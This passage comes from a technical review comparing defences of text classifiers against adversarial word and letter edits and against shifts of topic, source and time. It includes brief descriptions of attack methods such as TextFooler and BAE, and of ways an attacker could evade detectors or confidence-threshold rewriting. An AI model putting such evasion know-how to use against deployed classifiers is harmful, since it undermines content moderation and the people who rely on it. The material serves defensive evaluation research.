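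ATINTER hardly helped against BAE, which had also often evaded the detector in *Whispers of Doubt*. Gupta and colleagues suspect this is because BAE uses a language model to pick replacements. In their example, BAE changes "The government made a quick decision" to "The doctor made a quick decision". The result is a normal sentence, so a rewriter cannot detect that "doctor" is wrong.

### Why a rewriter may transfer further than a retrained classifier

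A rewriter learns to produce ordinary text whatever the alteration was, and it never needs the classifier's labels. A classifier trained on altered reviews learns which changes to ignore when judging sentiment, and this may not help with other changes or tasks. In the same experiments, adversarial training made BERT more vulnerable to letter edits on both film-review datasets. On SST-2, the share of DeepWordBug attacks that failed fell from 18.6% to 10.1%.

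T5 also learns English in pretraining, and larger versions learn more. Gupta and colleagues' smallest rewriter, with 60 million parameters, was barely better than no defence. Against their 3-billion-parameter rewriter, 39.3% of TextFooler attacks and 54.8% of DeepWordBug attacks on SST-2 failed, which are recovered shares of 0.36 and 0.44. The larger rewriter recovered more of the loss from letter edits than from the word swaps it had trained on. This makes sense if much of its skill at spelling comes from pretraining.

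The rewriter trained for BERT on SST-2 also worked with other classifiers. Against TextFooler, it raised the share of failed attacks by 20.1 points for RoBERTa and by about 15 points for two smaller models, DistilBERT and ALBERT.

Gupta and colleagues then placed this SST-2 rewriter in front of BERT classifiers for the other datasets:

| Dataset | No defence | Rewriter from SST-2 | Rewriter for this dataset |
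|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 10.7 | 29.3 | 21.1 |
| AG News | 18.2 | 30.8 | 73.0 |
| MNLI | 1.1 | 2.8 | 16.1 |

The figures are again percentages of TextFooler attacks that failed. On MR, the rewriter borrowed from SST-2 did better than the one trained on MR, probably because SST-2 has about six times as many training texts. The transfer from sentiment to news is more surprising, since both the subject and the labels differ. But the gain of 12.6 points is less than a quarter of the gain from a rewriter trained on news, so a developer with training texts should not rely on a borrowed one. On MNLI, the borrowed rewriter made almost no difference.

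### Detecting altered text and randomising it

The 2022 framework by Wang and colleagues, from *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models*, changes only the texts that a detector flags:

1. A BERT-based detector estimates the probability that the text is altered.
2. If the probability is below 0.5, the text goes to the classifier unchanged.
3. Otherwise, a spelling checker corrects the text, and the system replaces a random 25% of its words with synonyms from WordNet.
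4. The classifier labels the result. It has also trained on randomised texts, so that it can cope with them.

The random swaps can restore the correct label, because an attack usually finds a text that is only just misclassified. They also make the classifier's scores noisy, so it is harder for an attacker to work out which words matter.

Wang and colleagues trained the detector on four attacks and tested the framework on seven. SCPN paraphrases whole sentences, and GAN generates altered sentences with a neural network. BERT's clean accuracy on SST-2 was 92.6% without the defence and 92.4% with it.

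| Attack | Level | In the detector's training? | Undefended | Defended | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Letters | Yes | 19.8 | 61.7 | 0.58 |
| TextBugger | Letters | No | 30.6 | 67.7 | 0.60 |
| TextFooler | Words | Yes | 36.2 | 72.3 | 0.64 |
| BERT-Attack | Words | Yes | 11.8 | 65.1 | 0.66 |
| Genetic attack | Words | No | 43.2 | 73.2 | 0.61 |
| SCPN | Sentences | Yes | 71.8 | 81.8 | 0.48 |
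| GAN | Sentences | No | 79.1 | 85.4 | 0.47 |

The shares for new attacks almost exactly match those for familiar ones. But the detector had trained on at least one attack at each level, so the experiment shows transfer between attacks at the same level, not across levels. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attacks at the same level produce similar texts.

The results also depend on the attacker ignoring the detector. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues attacked an undefended BERT and accepted only altered texts that the detector would pass as normal. DeepWordBug's success rate on SST-2 fell from 78.6% to 2.3%, but TextFooler still succeeded 35.9% of the time. The framework passes such texts to its classifier unchanged. If that classifier is about as vulnerable as the undefended one, accuracy under TextFooler would be around 59% rather than the reported 72.3%. On IMDb, the same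 calculation gives about 54%, compared with the reported 89.2%.

Wang and colleagues tested an attacker who allows for the randomness by averaging the scores over five randomised copies of each candidate text. Averaging modestly lowered accuracy under TextFooler on SST-2, from 72.3% to 65.8%.

### Fixed texts and live attacks

Wang and colleagues also tried back-translation, which translates a text into another language and back. When they applied it to SST-2 texts that TextFooler had already altered, it raised accuracy from 36.2% to 76.6%, more than any of the random methods did. Accuracy fell to 36.0%, the same as with no defence, when they let the attacker query the system with back-translation in place. Random synonym swaps gave 74.5% in that test.

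Their explanation is that the translation model is another neural network, which an attacker can also fool. Tests on fixed texts, like those in the spam study, can therefore overstate how well rewriting protects a classifier.

### TextShield

TextShield, the detector and corrector by Shen and colleagues, uses information from inside the classifier. Word-level attacks tend to change the words that influence the prediction most, so TextShield measures each word's influence, or saliency, in four ways. The simplest is the gradient of the predicted label's probability with respect to the word's vector. For each measure, a small recurrent network processes the sequence of saliencies, and a final layer combines the four outputs and classifies the text as altered or unaltered.

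If it is, the corrector replaces every word whose saliency R exceeds a threshold:

R > β · (R_max − R_min) + R_min

The corrector replaces a word with its most frequent synonym, and β = 0.4 worked best. Suppose an attacker has changed "beautiful" to "comely" in the film review, and the saliencies are 0.9 for "comely", 0.5 for "relentless", 0.3 for "downbeat" and 0.1 for "darkness". The threshold is 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.1) + 0.1 = 0.42, so the corrector replaces "comely" but also "relentless", which the attacker did not change.

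Shen and colleagues trained TextShield's detector without examples of the attack under test. Against TextFooler, TextShield raised BERT's accuracy from 28.0% to 86.5% on IMDb and from 45.5% to 89.5% on AG News, a recovered share of about 0.9 on both. It lowered clean accuracy on IMDb from 92.3% to 88.3%. Its accuracy under the genetic attack on IMDb was 90.5%, higher than its clean accuracy. Accuracy could not rise this way if an attacker were targeting TextShield on the same reviews, because the attacker could leave misclassified reviews unchanged. The test used 1,000 altered texts prepared in advance, so it has the weakness seen with back-translation.

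They then tested the detector alone on other kinds of attack. The table gives its F1 scores.

| Attack | AG News | IMDb | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four word-level attacks, average | 92.5 | 93.3 | 92.9 |
| Visual (letters) | 84.9 | 84.9 | 85.1 |
| PAWS (sentences) | 80.9 | 80.3 | 80.4 |
| T3 (sentences) | 76.9 | 81.4 | 80.1 |

Detection therefore partly transfers, losing about 8 points on letter edits and 11 to 16 on altered sentences. But the scores do not measure whether the classifier would label these texts correctly after correction. The corrector looks up synonyms, and a misspelled word usually has none.

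### Do general defences score below specialised ones?

Shen and colleagues argue that generality and performance seem to conflict. They say that defences meant for attacks at every level, such as SHIELD, which replaces BERT's last layer with a random mixture of small networks, score below the best methods designed for one level. They cite other studies for this and did not test it themselves.

Some evidence supports them. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, a spelling corrector restored more of the accuracy lost to inserted letters than the more general DISP did. Wang and colleagues' comparison under TextFooler is evidence against them. It includes DISP and SAFER, the method that votes over random synonym swaps. The figures are accuracy under attack in per cent, with clean accuracy in brackets.

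| Defence | SST-2 | MR | IMDb | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISP | 69.9 (91.1) | 42.2 (82.0) | 82.0 (91.7) | 35.1 (76.3) |
| SAFER (words only) | 75.1 (90.8) | 55.4 (79.0) | 88.1 (91.3) | 54.7 (82.1) |
| Detector and randomisation | 72.3 (92.4) | 66.2 (86.4) | 89.2 (92.3) | 68.1 (82.7) |

The general framework beat the synonym-specific defence on three of the four datasets and had higher clean accuracy on all four. In the ATINTER study, SHIELD also resisted TextFooler better than SAFER on three of four datasets, although neither was much better than no defence.

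Scores from different studies can't show whether general or specialised defences work better, because differences in set-up change the scores more than any gap between the two does. Wang and colleagues report an accuracy of 75.1% for SAFER on SST-2 under TextFooler, but the figures in the ATINTER study imply about 8% for the same defence, dataset and attack. The ATINTER study used 30 random copies per text instead of the original method's 100. Its version of the attack was also harsher, since undefended BERT scored about 4% there, compared with 36.2% in Wang and colleagues' study.

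The claim is most convincing for misspellings, because a program can often reverse them exactly. A specialised method has less of an advantage with synonym swaps.

### Large language models as rewriters

A developer can now ask a large language model to rewrite inputs without training it for the task. *Large Language Model Sentinel* (2024) describes such a system, in which one model cleans the text before another classifies it.

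Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Text Purification*, used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to rewrite AG News texts that TextFooler had altered. BERT's accuracy rose from 19.4% to 81.3%, but the prompt included the correct label, which a deployed system would not know, and asked for a sentence that a classifier would label that way. With a prompt that only asked for a paraphrase, accuracy was 52.7%, which recovers a little under half of the accuracy lost to the attack. The altered texts were also fixed in advance, so the test did not cover attacks that adapt to the rewriting.

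*Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* (O'Brien, Ng and colleagues, 2024) tested rewriting on natural shifts. A 7-billion-parameter language model writes four new versions of each text, and the classifier labels these and the original. For BERT, the system averages the five sets of probabilities. In the simpler variant, the language model paraphrases the text. In the other, in-context rewriting, its prompt contains 16 unlabelled training texts and an instruction to write in their style, so that the classifier gets text closer to its training data.

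The sentiment classifier was trained on Amazon reviews and the toxicity classifier on comments from a news site. O'Brien and colleagues tested each on three datasets from other sources. For news topics, they used AG News items restyled as social-media posts. The figures are BERT's accuracies in per cent.

| | Sentiment | Toxicity | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted text, no rewriting | 52.1 | 53.9 | 88.6 |
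| Shifted text, paraphrases | 55.2 | 64.7 | 89.0 |
| Shifted text, in-context rewriting | 57.2 | 61.1 | 89.7 |
| Recovered share, in-context rewriting | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Clean text, no rewriting | 90.4 | 88.5 | 94.4 |
| Clean text, in-context rewriting | 90.9 | 91.5 | 93.5 |

This is one of the few defences in this area with a measured gain on natural shifts, and it does not reduce clean accuracy on average. The gain is modest, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that it does not undo the damage from the shift. The gain also shrinks with larger classifiers. BERT gained 4.5 points on average and T5 gained 2.7, while Falcon-7B, a language model that classified texts from examples in its prompt, lost 0.7.

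The language model used to rewrite inputs sometimes classifies them better than the original classifier does. When O'Brien and colleagues asked the language model to label shifted toxicity data directly, it reached 71.8%, well above BERT with rewriting. But it scored only 76.3% on the toxicity data that BERT had trained on.

*On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (Yang, Tab and colleagues, 2024) tests whether rewriting inputs for one kind of shift helps with another. One method repeatedly inspects and cleans the input to counter attacks, and the other is in-context rewriting. The paper tests each method both on altered inputs and on product reviews and medical cases, and reports limited transfer.

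In their tests on altered SST-2 inputs, rewriting helped some models and hurt others. The method designed for attacks lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy by 9 points and Llama-2-13B's by 19, but raised that of Mixtral, a larger model, by 5. In-context rewriting left Llama-2-7B's accuracy unchanged, raised Llama-2-13B's by 4 points and lowered Mixtral's by 11. Each model did its own rewriting, so a weak model may have damaged the text before classifying it. The samples are small and the models old, and a current model would probably rewrite more faithfully.

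### When rewriting changes the meaning

A rewriter can remove evidence for the correct label along with the alteration. One of the random methods that Wang and colleagues tried replaces part of a sentence with a language model's suggestion. It turned a "musical from India" into a "musical from China", and "music, dance, song, and high drama" into "music, drama, drama, and romantic drama". The review is still positive, but details that matter for classifying its country or genre have changed. This method lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 92.6% to 86.2%.

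Large language models make smoother changes that are harder to notice. The prompt for in-context rewriting allows the model to change details if necessary. For toxicity, O'Brien and colleagues found that rewriting helped only with non-toxic comments, possibly because a language model rewrites insults more politely. This would help the classifier recognise harmless comments that look rude, but it would also hide toxic ones. Moderators should therefore check the error rates for each label as well as the overall accuracy.

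*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) tested classifiers that predict an author's traits from a text. After a language model had rewritten the texts, the classifiers predicted older authors more often, with a shift of about one standard deviation, and stronger moral concerns. Rewriting had made different writers' styles more alike, which helps when style is a distraction but does harm when the label depends on it.

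### Rare words and dialect

A detector of altered text has to distinguish attacks from ordinary but unusual text. Wang and colleagues found that 100 altered examples were enough to raise a detector's accuracy on DeepWordBug's letter edits from 72.7% to 95.0%, but only from 67.0% to 74.6% on TextFooler's word swaps. They think letter edits are easy to learn because the edits produce out-of-vocabulary words. If so, the detector may also flag new names, slang and dialect spellings. None of the tests above measured this on dialect text.

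Even on SST-2, a standard set of film reviews, the detector's precision and recall imply that it flagged about 1% to 9% of unaltered reviews, depending on the test. If attacks are rare, many of the texts it flags will therefore be ordinary, as with the spam filters.

The harm from mistaking dialect for an attack depends on what happens to a flagged text. A system that rejects it, as the detector in *Whispers of Doubt* does, would block people for writing in their own dialect. Randomising the text is less harmful, but replacing dialect words with synonyms could still remove what the label depends on. *ExplainableGuard* (2025) criticises many defences for not explaining why they treat an input as an attack. An explanation such as "unknown word: prepone" would at least let a human reviewer spot the mistake.

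### The cost in time

ATINTER took 95 milliseconds per text, while SHIELD, which adds no second model, took 22. TextShield takes 80 to 90 milliseconds, most of it in the detector, while BERT alone takes 20 to 30. These delays hardly matter for a single comment, but a site with millions of comments a day needs several times as much hardware. Writing four new versions of each text with a 7-billion-parameter model takes far more computation, although O'Brien and colleagues found that most of the gain comes from the first two.

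They also reduced the cost by rewriting only when the classifier is unsure. Their measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the predicted probabilities:

H = −Σ p ln p

For three labels with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy H is about 0.11, and for 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 it is about 1.03. The system rewrites a text only if H is above a threshold, which the developer sets using labelled data from the training distribution. With in-context rewriting for BERT, this rule avoided 57.7% of rewrites on average. Compared with rewriting every text, the gain on shifted sentiment data fell only from 5.1 to 4.3 points, but the gain on toxicity data fell from 7.2 to 4.5.

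The confidence threshold misses inputs that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence. Many attacks stop as soon as the label flips, which tends to leave the classifier unsure, so their texts would usually reach the rewriter. An attacker could avoid the rewriter by continuing to edit until the classifier gives the wrong label a high probability.

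## Larger pretrained models and shifts of topic, source and time

A classifier can get a comment on an unfamiliar topic wrong even when the comment contains no typo, swapped word or odd spelling for a corrector or rewriter to repair. The defences described so far might still help if they make a classifier more stable on unfamiliar text in general. Alternatively, a base model with more pretraining might cope so well that a developer needs no special defence. Researchers can test both ideas on benchmarks of natural shift.

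### Three benchmarks and how their makers chose the tests

*WILDS* (2020) collects datasets with shifts that occur in practice, including two for text classification. In *GLUE-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned models on the GLUE language-understanding tasks and tested them on 15 datasets, mostly from other sources. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) built BOSS, which has five tasks, each with one training dataset and three test datasets from other sources. The table gives scores in per cent for models without a defence.

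| Benchmark and task | Model | Familiar text | Shifted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| WILDS, toxic comments | DistilBERT | 92.2 (all comments) | 56.0 (worst group) |
| WILDS, Amazon reviews | DistilBERT | 71.9 (average) | 53.8 (user at the 10th percentile) |
| GLUE-X, average of eight tasks | ELECTRA-large, the best of 19 | 89.2 | 74.6 |
| BOSS, Amazon reviews to film reviews | T5-large | 90.9 | 75.2 |
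| BOSS, Amazon reviews to tweets | T5-large | 90.9 | 49.9 |

These losses are large partly because the benchmarks' makers wanted hard tests. For sentiment, Yuan and colleagues trained T5-large on Amazon product reviews with three labels (positive, negative and neutral) and tested it on six other datasets. It scored 92.7% on IMDb film reviews and 89.3% on Yelp reviews, but 75.2% on SST, 49.9% on tweets and 47.4% on DynaSent, a set of deliberately difficult sentences that people and models collected. BOSS includes only the last three. *WILDS* likewise leaves out datasets on which ordinary models lost little accuracy. The benchmarks therefore show how much accuracy a classifier can lose when the source changes, but not how often such losses occur.

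Yuan and colleagues also measured how similar the datasets are by averaging the sentence vectors in each and comparing the averages. These similarity scores predicted difficulty poorly. Yelp and DynaSent have a similarity of 89 out of 100 to each other, and Yelp's similarity to Amazon is 49 while DynaSent's is 57, yet accuracy was 89.3% on Yelp and 47.4% on DynaSent. The high score on IMDb also has a simpler cause, which is that IMDb has no neutral reviews.

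Some of the shifts in BOSS and GLUE-X are artificial. BOSS's toxicity task includes AdvCivil, a set of comments altered by automatic attacks, and GLUE-X includes HANS, a set of sentence pairs generated from templates.

As noted earlier, clean accuracy may be too high a target under a natural shift, because the new texts may be harder to judge. A method in *WILDS* checks for this by training a second model on a mixture of old and new texts and testing both models on the new ones. If the second model does well, the first model's drop in accuracy comes from the shift rather than the difficulty of the texts. This method requires many labelled texts from the new source, so for its two text tasks *WILDS* instead compares the worst-off group with the average. On Amazon reviews, part of that gap is inevitable, because the user at the 10th percentile is always below the average. Accuracy for such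 users was similar whether or not the training data contained other reviews by the same people, so the 18-point gap mostly reflects differences between users.

### Defences against altered text, tested on natural shift

Yuan and colleagues compared five published methods with plain fine-tuning. EDA makes random edits to the training texts, such as deleting words or replacing them with synonyms. FreeLB perturbs word vectors (see the section on synonym swaps). Label smoothing changes the loss function to make the model less confident, and focal loss changes it to give hard examples more weight. Clark and colleagues designed the fifth method, an ensemble, to remove known shortcuts. The figures are accuracies in per cent, and "contracts" stands for ContractNLI, whose premises are legal contracts.

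| Training | Amazon (familiar) | DynaSent | Tweets | SST | MNLI (familiar) | ANLI | Contracts | WANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 90.9 | 47.4 | 49.9 | 75.2 | 89.4 | 36.2 | 37.1 | 63.3 |
| EDA | 91.7 | 46.4 | 48.0 | 75.8 | 65.6 | 34.5 | 46.3 | 46.4 |
| FreeLB | 91.4 | 47.9 | 47.9 | 76.7 | 89.8 | 36.1 | 40.9 | 63.6 |
| Label smoothing | 90.2 | 47.3 | 46.4 | 76.2 | 89.7 | 36.5 | 39.4 | 62.9 |
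| Focal loss | 91.0 | 46.2 | 50.1 | 76.8 | 89.2 | 36.5 | 39.3 | 63.3 |
| Shortcut ensemble | 50.7 | 41.8 | 55.0 | 63.4 | 77.7 | 35.2 | 17.8 | 17.8 |

FreeLB was the best of the five, but the share of lost accuracy it recovered on the six shifted sets ranged from −0.05 to 0.10. In Bouri and Saoud's comparison, it recovered 0.23 of the accuracy that BERT lost to synonym swaps on IMDb. The base models differ, so the comparison is not controlled, but the results suggest that little of FreeLB's benefit carries over to new sources.

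EDA did not help on sentiment and lowered the score on MNLI itself by 24 points, probably because deleting or moving a word often changes whether one sentence follows from another, so the copies had wrong labels. Its one large gain, on contracts, is doubtful. Two language models that Yuan and colleagues tested there without fine-tuning both scored exactly 46.29%, which suggests that each gave every pair the same label. EDA scored 46.25%, so its model may have done nearly the same. The shortcut ensemble did worst. Sentiment has no obvious counterpart to word overlap, so it is unclear what the method should discount.

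On toxicity, FreeLB raised accuracy on the attacked comments in AdvCivil from 57.5% to 63.6% and lowered it slightly on hateful tweets and on machine-written toxic text. This pattern is plausible for a defence against altered text, but plain fine-tuning scores 50.7% on AdvCivil elsewhere in the study, and the 6.8-point difference between the two baselines is larger than FreeLB's 6.1-point gain. Yuan and colleagues give the model as T5-base, but the sentiment scores for plain fine-tuning match those of T5-large, so there is also some doubt about which model they used.

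*WILDS* tested methods that use information about where each text comes from. CORAL and IRM penalise differences between the model's representations of different groups, and GroupDRO minimises the loss of the worst group. On toxic comments, CORAL raised accuracy on the worst group from 56.0% to 65.6%, IRM to 66.3% and GroupDRO to 70.0% (recovered shares of 0.27, 0.28 and 0.39). *WILDS* attributes the CORAL and IRM gains to its own implementation, which repeats examples from the minority group. That agrees with the 2026 tests on clinical notes, where balancing the data worked best. On Amazon reviews, none of the three methods beat plain training.

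Yang and colleagues compared ways of fine-tuning. With RoBERTa on MNLI, training only the classification head gave low accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar text. Training the head first and then the whole model worked slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning.

The later results described in earlier sections are only a little better. Rewriting inputs recovered at most about a fifth of the loss on new sources, and defences against inference shortcuts barely changed accuracy on film reviews.

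### A better model or a more robust one

Larger models often score higher on shifted text, but they usually score higher on clean text too. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) introduced effective robustness to separate the two effects. It is the accuracy under shift beyond what clean accuracy predicts:

ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_clean(f))

Here β(x) is the shifted accuracy that an ordinary model with clean accuracy x would have. As *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) explains, researchers estimate β from a collection of ordinary models. They convert each clean and shifted accuracy p to logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, and fit a straight line that predicts the shifted logit from the clean one. Using logits keeps the predicted accuracy between 0% and 100%.

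Suppose the line is logit(β(x)) = logit(x) − 1, so that the shift divides the odds of a correct answer by e ≈ 2.72. A classifier with 90% clean accuracy has odds of 9 to 1, which the shift reduces to 3.31 to 1, or 76.8% accuracy. The table compares this classifier with three invented alternatives.

| Classifier | Clean | Shifted | Predicted from clean | Effective robustness | Change under shift |
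|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90 | 76.8 | 76.8 | 0 | – |
| Larger base model | 95 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 0 | +10.7 |
| Ordinary, defence A | 90 | 82.0 | 76.8 | +5.2 | +5.2 |
| Ordinary, defence B | 85 | 70.0 | 67.6 | +2.4 | −6.8 |

The larger model has the highest accuracy on the shifted text, but that accuracy is exactly what its clean accuracy predicts, so it has no effective robustness. Defence A makes the classifier more robust. Defence B has positive effective robustness only because it lowers clean accuracy so much. By the 2020 study's criterion, a useful defence must therefore also improve relative robustness, shown in the last column.

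The recovered share is a fair measure of a defence only when the base model stays the same, because otherwise it mixes these effects. Measured against the ordinary classifier, the larger model would have a share of 0.81 and defence A only 0.39.

By this measure, most of the progress in *GLUE-X* comes from better models. A straight line fitted to the average scores of the 19 fine-tuned models accounts for 93% of the variation in their shifted scores. The line uses raw scores instead of logits because the averages mix accuracy with other measures. The remaining differences are small but large enough to matter when choosing a model. T5-base and ELECTRA-base both score 85.9 on GLUE, but T5-base scores 70.1 on the shifted sets and ELECTRA-base 67.8. T5-small, one of the smallest models in the study, lies 2.6 points above the line. Size alone reduced the relative loss only slightly, from 18.6%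 for T5 with 61 million parameters to 17.0% with 738 million.

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that enlarging an image classifier's training set without changing the data distribution improves the model but leaves its effective robustness the same. Training on different data can make the model more robust.

### Where clean accuracy is a poor guide

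The method requires a regular relationship between clean and shifted accuracy, which does not always hold in text classification. Yuan and colleagues varied model size, the amount of training and data, and the number of trainable parameters. Shifted accuracy rose steadily with clean accuracy for sentiment and most toxicity tests, but for inference it first fell and then rose. They suggest that moderately capable models learn to rely on word overlap, which raises clean accuracy but lowers shifted accuracy, and that stronger models learn enough of the real task to overcome this.

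On AdvCivil, models that did better on ordinary comments did worse on attacked ones. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the extra accuracy on ordinary comments came from shortcuts that the attacks removed. A developer who relied on the trend from another dataset would have expected the opposite. Yang and colleagues also found an inverse relationship on one of two paraphrase tasks, but they had relatively little test data for that task.

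### Fine-tuned classifiers and prompted language models

Hendrycks and colleagues argued for pretraining in their 2020 paper, *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*. Their tests, as Li and colleagues describe them, included reviews split by type of product or restaurant, and a shift from critics' short film reviews (SST) to laypeople's long ones (IMDb). Such splits are weak tests today. The average sentence vectors of SST and IMDb have a similarity of 85 out of 100 by Yuan and colleagues' measure, and some sentiment classifiers do no worse on reviews from a new source, as an earlier section described.

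BOSS gives a harder comparison and includes models that learn the task from a prompt instead of by fine-tuning. The prompted models below received a few labelled examples from the familiar dataset. Accuracies are again in per cent.

| Model | Amazon | DynaSent | Tweets | SST | MNLI | ANLI | Contracts | WANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large, fine-tuned | 90.9 | 47.4 | 49.9 | 75.2 | 89.4 | 36.2 | 37.1 | 63.3 |
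| T5-3B, fine-tuned | 90.6 | 51.1 | 50.9 | 74.1 | 90.6 | 46.0 | 44.6 | 65.2 |
| LLaMA-7B, prompted | 84.3 | 55.2 | 42.7 | 59.1 | 39.8 | 33.5 | 19.3 | 38.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompted | 87.8 | 77.2 | 65.3 | 75.1 | 68.1 | 49.5 | 49.6 | 49.5 |

Making T5 about four times as large raised accuracy by ten points on ANLI but hardly changed it on sentiment. GPT-3.5 Turbo beat the fine-tuned T5-large by 30 points on DynaSent and 15 on tweets, but trailed it on both familiar datasets and, by 14 points, on WANLI. Yuan and colleagues recommend fine-tuning a small model for text like the training data and prompting a large one for text from elsewhere. This advice fits the averages reasonably well, but not the results on SST and WANLI.

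Some of GPT-3.5's advantage may arise because the labels mean different things in Amazon reviews and tweets. A neutral Amazon review is presumably one with a middling star rating, which often contains both praise and complaints, while a neutral tweet may express no opinion. A classifier that has learned Amazon's meaning of "neutral" will misclassify such tweets even if their vocabulary is familiar. This would be concept shift, which a defence that keeps the old labels cannot fix.

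Effective robustness would exaggerate the advantage of the prompted models, because a model trained on Amazon reviews has an edge on Amazon's test set that a prompted model lacks. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) calls the usual measure "single-ID" because it uses one in-distribution test set, and plots the same image classifiers against two different in-distribution test sets. If the comparison used tweets as the in-distribution test set, GPT-3.5 would look less remarkable.

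It is also hard to tell which texts are new to a language model, because its pretraining data may include the test sets. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this and count only text published after the model's data collection as a confirmed shift. In their 2024 study of rewriting, Yang, Tab and colleagues assumed that their product reviews and medical cases were new to the models.

These models are three years old, but newer ones have not made narrow defences unnecessary. The larger Qwen2.5 model tested by Tao and colleagues still benefited from training on noisy text when typos were heavy. GPT-5 and other current models missed many tweets about opioids after the testers changed the slang. However, some defences, such as the input rewriting discussed in the previous section, do become less useful as the classifier improves.

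### Detectors of machine-written text

The clearest recent measurements of topic and source shift come from *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, a July 2026 study of classifiers that separate human-written from machine-written text. On familiar data, RoBERTa fine-tuned without any special components matched or beat the specialised detectors built for three of the study's four benchmarks, and roughly matched the best published detector on the fourth.

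They then changed only the topic. MAGE, one of the benchmarks, covers ten kinds of text, so they held out each in turn, training the detector on the other nine and using the same text generators in training and testing. They measured the catch rate, the share of machine-written texts the detector finds when its threshold is set to wrongly flag 1% of human-written ones. It was 80.1% on MAGE's ordinary test set but averaged 58.8% over the ten unfamiliar topics, ranging from 86.6% on Reddit debates to 27.4% on news summaries.

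Moving between benchmarks, which usually changes the generators as well, did more harm. The table gives catch rates in per cent.

| Trained on | Peer reviews (IntelLabs) | Mixed topics (MAGE) | Academic text (FAID) | Mixed topics (MIRAGE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 99.9 | 3.4 | 34.0 | 26.2 |
| MAGE | 52.9 | 80.1 | 3.8 | 24.2 |
| FAID | 83.2 | 3.5 | 92.4 | 37.5 |
| MIRAGE | 89.1 | 11.9 | 4.2 | 78.4 |

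The MIRAGE detector caught 4.2% of FAID's machine-written texts at this threshold, although its AUC there was 0.92. The AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that would flag far too many human writers. The MAGE detector transferred better to HC3, an early set of answers by people and by ChatGPT, where it caught 89.6% of the machine-written texts. The shift experiments use a single random seed, so small differences mean little.

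A natural response is to train on more sources. The researchers pooled three benchmarks in several ways and tested on the fourth. The table gives AUC.

| Benchmark left out | Detector trained on it | Best detector from a single other source | Best pooled detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| MAGE | 0.982 | 0.725 | 0.610 |
| FAID | 0.997 | 0.920 | 0.828 |
| MIRAGE | 0.976 | 0.828 | 0.868 |

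Pooling was clearly worse than the best single source on MAGE and FAID. This comparison favours the single sources, since a developer could not know in advance which would be best, but the pooled detectors also did far worse than those trained on the right data. The researchers' explanation is that no training set can cover every topic. Another possible cause is that the benchmarks define machine-written text differently. MIRAGE's machine texts include human texts that a model polished or rewrote, while FAID has a separate class for text written jointly by a person and a model. Pooling then produces inconsistent labels, which adding more data cannot fix.

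### Confident errors and a few labelled texts

On the ten unfamiliar MAGE topics, the detector gave 99.4% of the texts a probability of at most 0.05 or at least 0.95 of being machine-written, but only 69% of these predictions were correct. Nearly all the errors were human-written texts classified as machine-written. Of 5,000 human-written texts, 3,019 received a probability of 0.95 or more.

This makes any rule that acts only on uncertain inputs ineffective, including the entropy threshold for rewriting in the previous section. It also makes the catch rates above optimistic for deployment, because choosing a threshold that flags 1% of human-written texts requires human-written texts from the new topic. A developer who kept an ordinary threshold of 0.5 would flag more than 60% of the human-written texts on that topic.

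The study tries to adapt the detector with ten labelled texts per class from the new topic. During training, it treats each known topic as a separate small task and looks for starting parameters from which a few learning steps are enough for any topic. This raised the average catch rate from 58.8% to 62.5%. Combining the plain and adapted detectors raised it to 69.0%, about half of the loss relative to MAGE's ordinary test set. The combined probability is

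p = w · p_plain + (1 − w) · p_adapted, with w = 2 |p_plain − 0.5|.

The formula gives the plain detector more weight the more confident it is, which limits how many of its errors the combination can correct. If the plain detector gives a human-written text a probability of 0.95, then w = 0.9 and the combined probability p is at least 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, whatever the adapted detector's output, so the text is still misclassified at a threshold of 0.5. The catch rate improves because the combination reorders texts near the top of the scale, which helps only a developer who can use labelled data to set a very high threshold.

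Additional labelled data from the target distribution helped much more. On FAID's three-way task, the plain detector's accuracy fell from 93.7% on familiar academic text to 72.7% on English-exam essays. Further fine-tuning on a validation set of such essays raised it to 91.5%, a recovered share of 0.90. This is ordinary training on the new distribution, so it doesn't show whether the detector would be robust to a different shift.

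### Later periods

Time shifts can be mild. *WILDS* examined changes over time in Amazon and Yelp reviews, along with other shifts, and many of them caused only modest losses. This is plausible because the vocabulary of praise and complaint changes slowly. Time shifts do more harm to detectors of machine-written text, since the generators keep changing. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* evaluates a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise GPT-2's output. Without further training, its catch rate on the four benchmarks was between 1.1% and 19.7%, and its AUC on MIRAGE was 0.51, about the same as guessing.

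The topics changed too, so the age of the generators is not the whole explanation. Results from FAID partly separate the two effects. The plain detector was 92.7% accurate on academic text from three unfamiliar generators, one point lower than on familiar ones, but its accuracy fell 21 points on a new kind of text from familiar generators. The three unfamiliar generators were not necessarily newer than the ones in training, so a large jump in writing quality could still reduce accuracy by more than one point.

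Labels can also be unreliable for newer text. For its peer-review benchmark, the study uses only reviews from before ChatGPT, because those from 2023 onwards may contain text written by a language model even when a person submitted them. Accuracy on recent reviews is therefore hard to measure.

### Has scale removed the problem or moved it?

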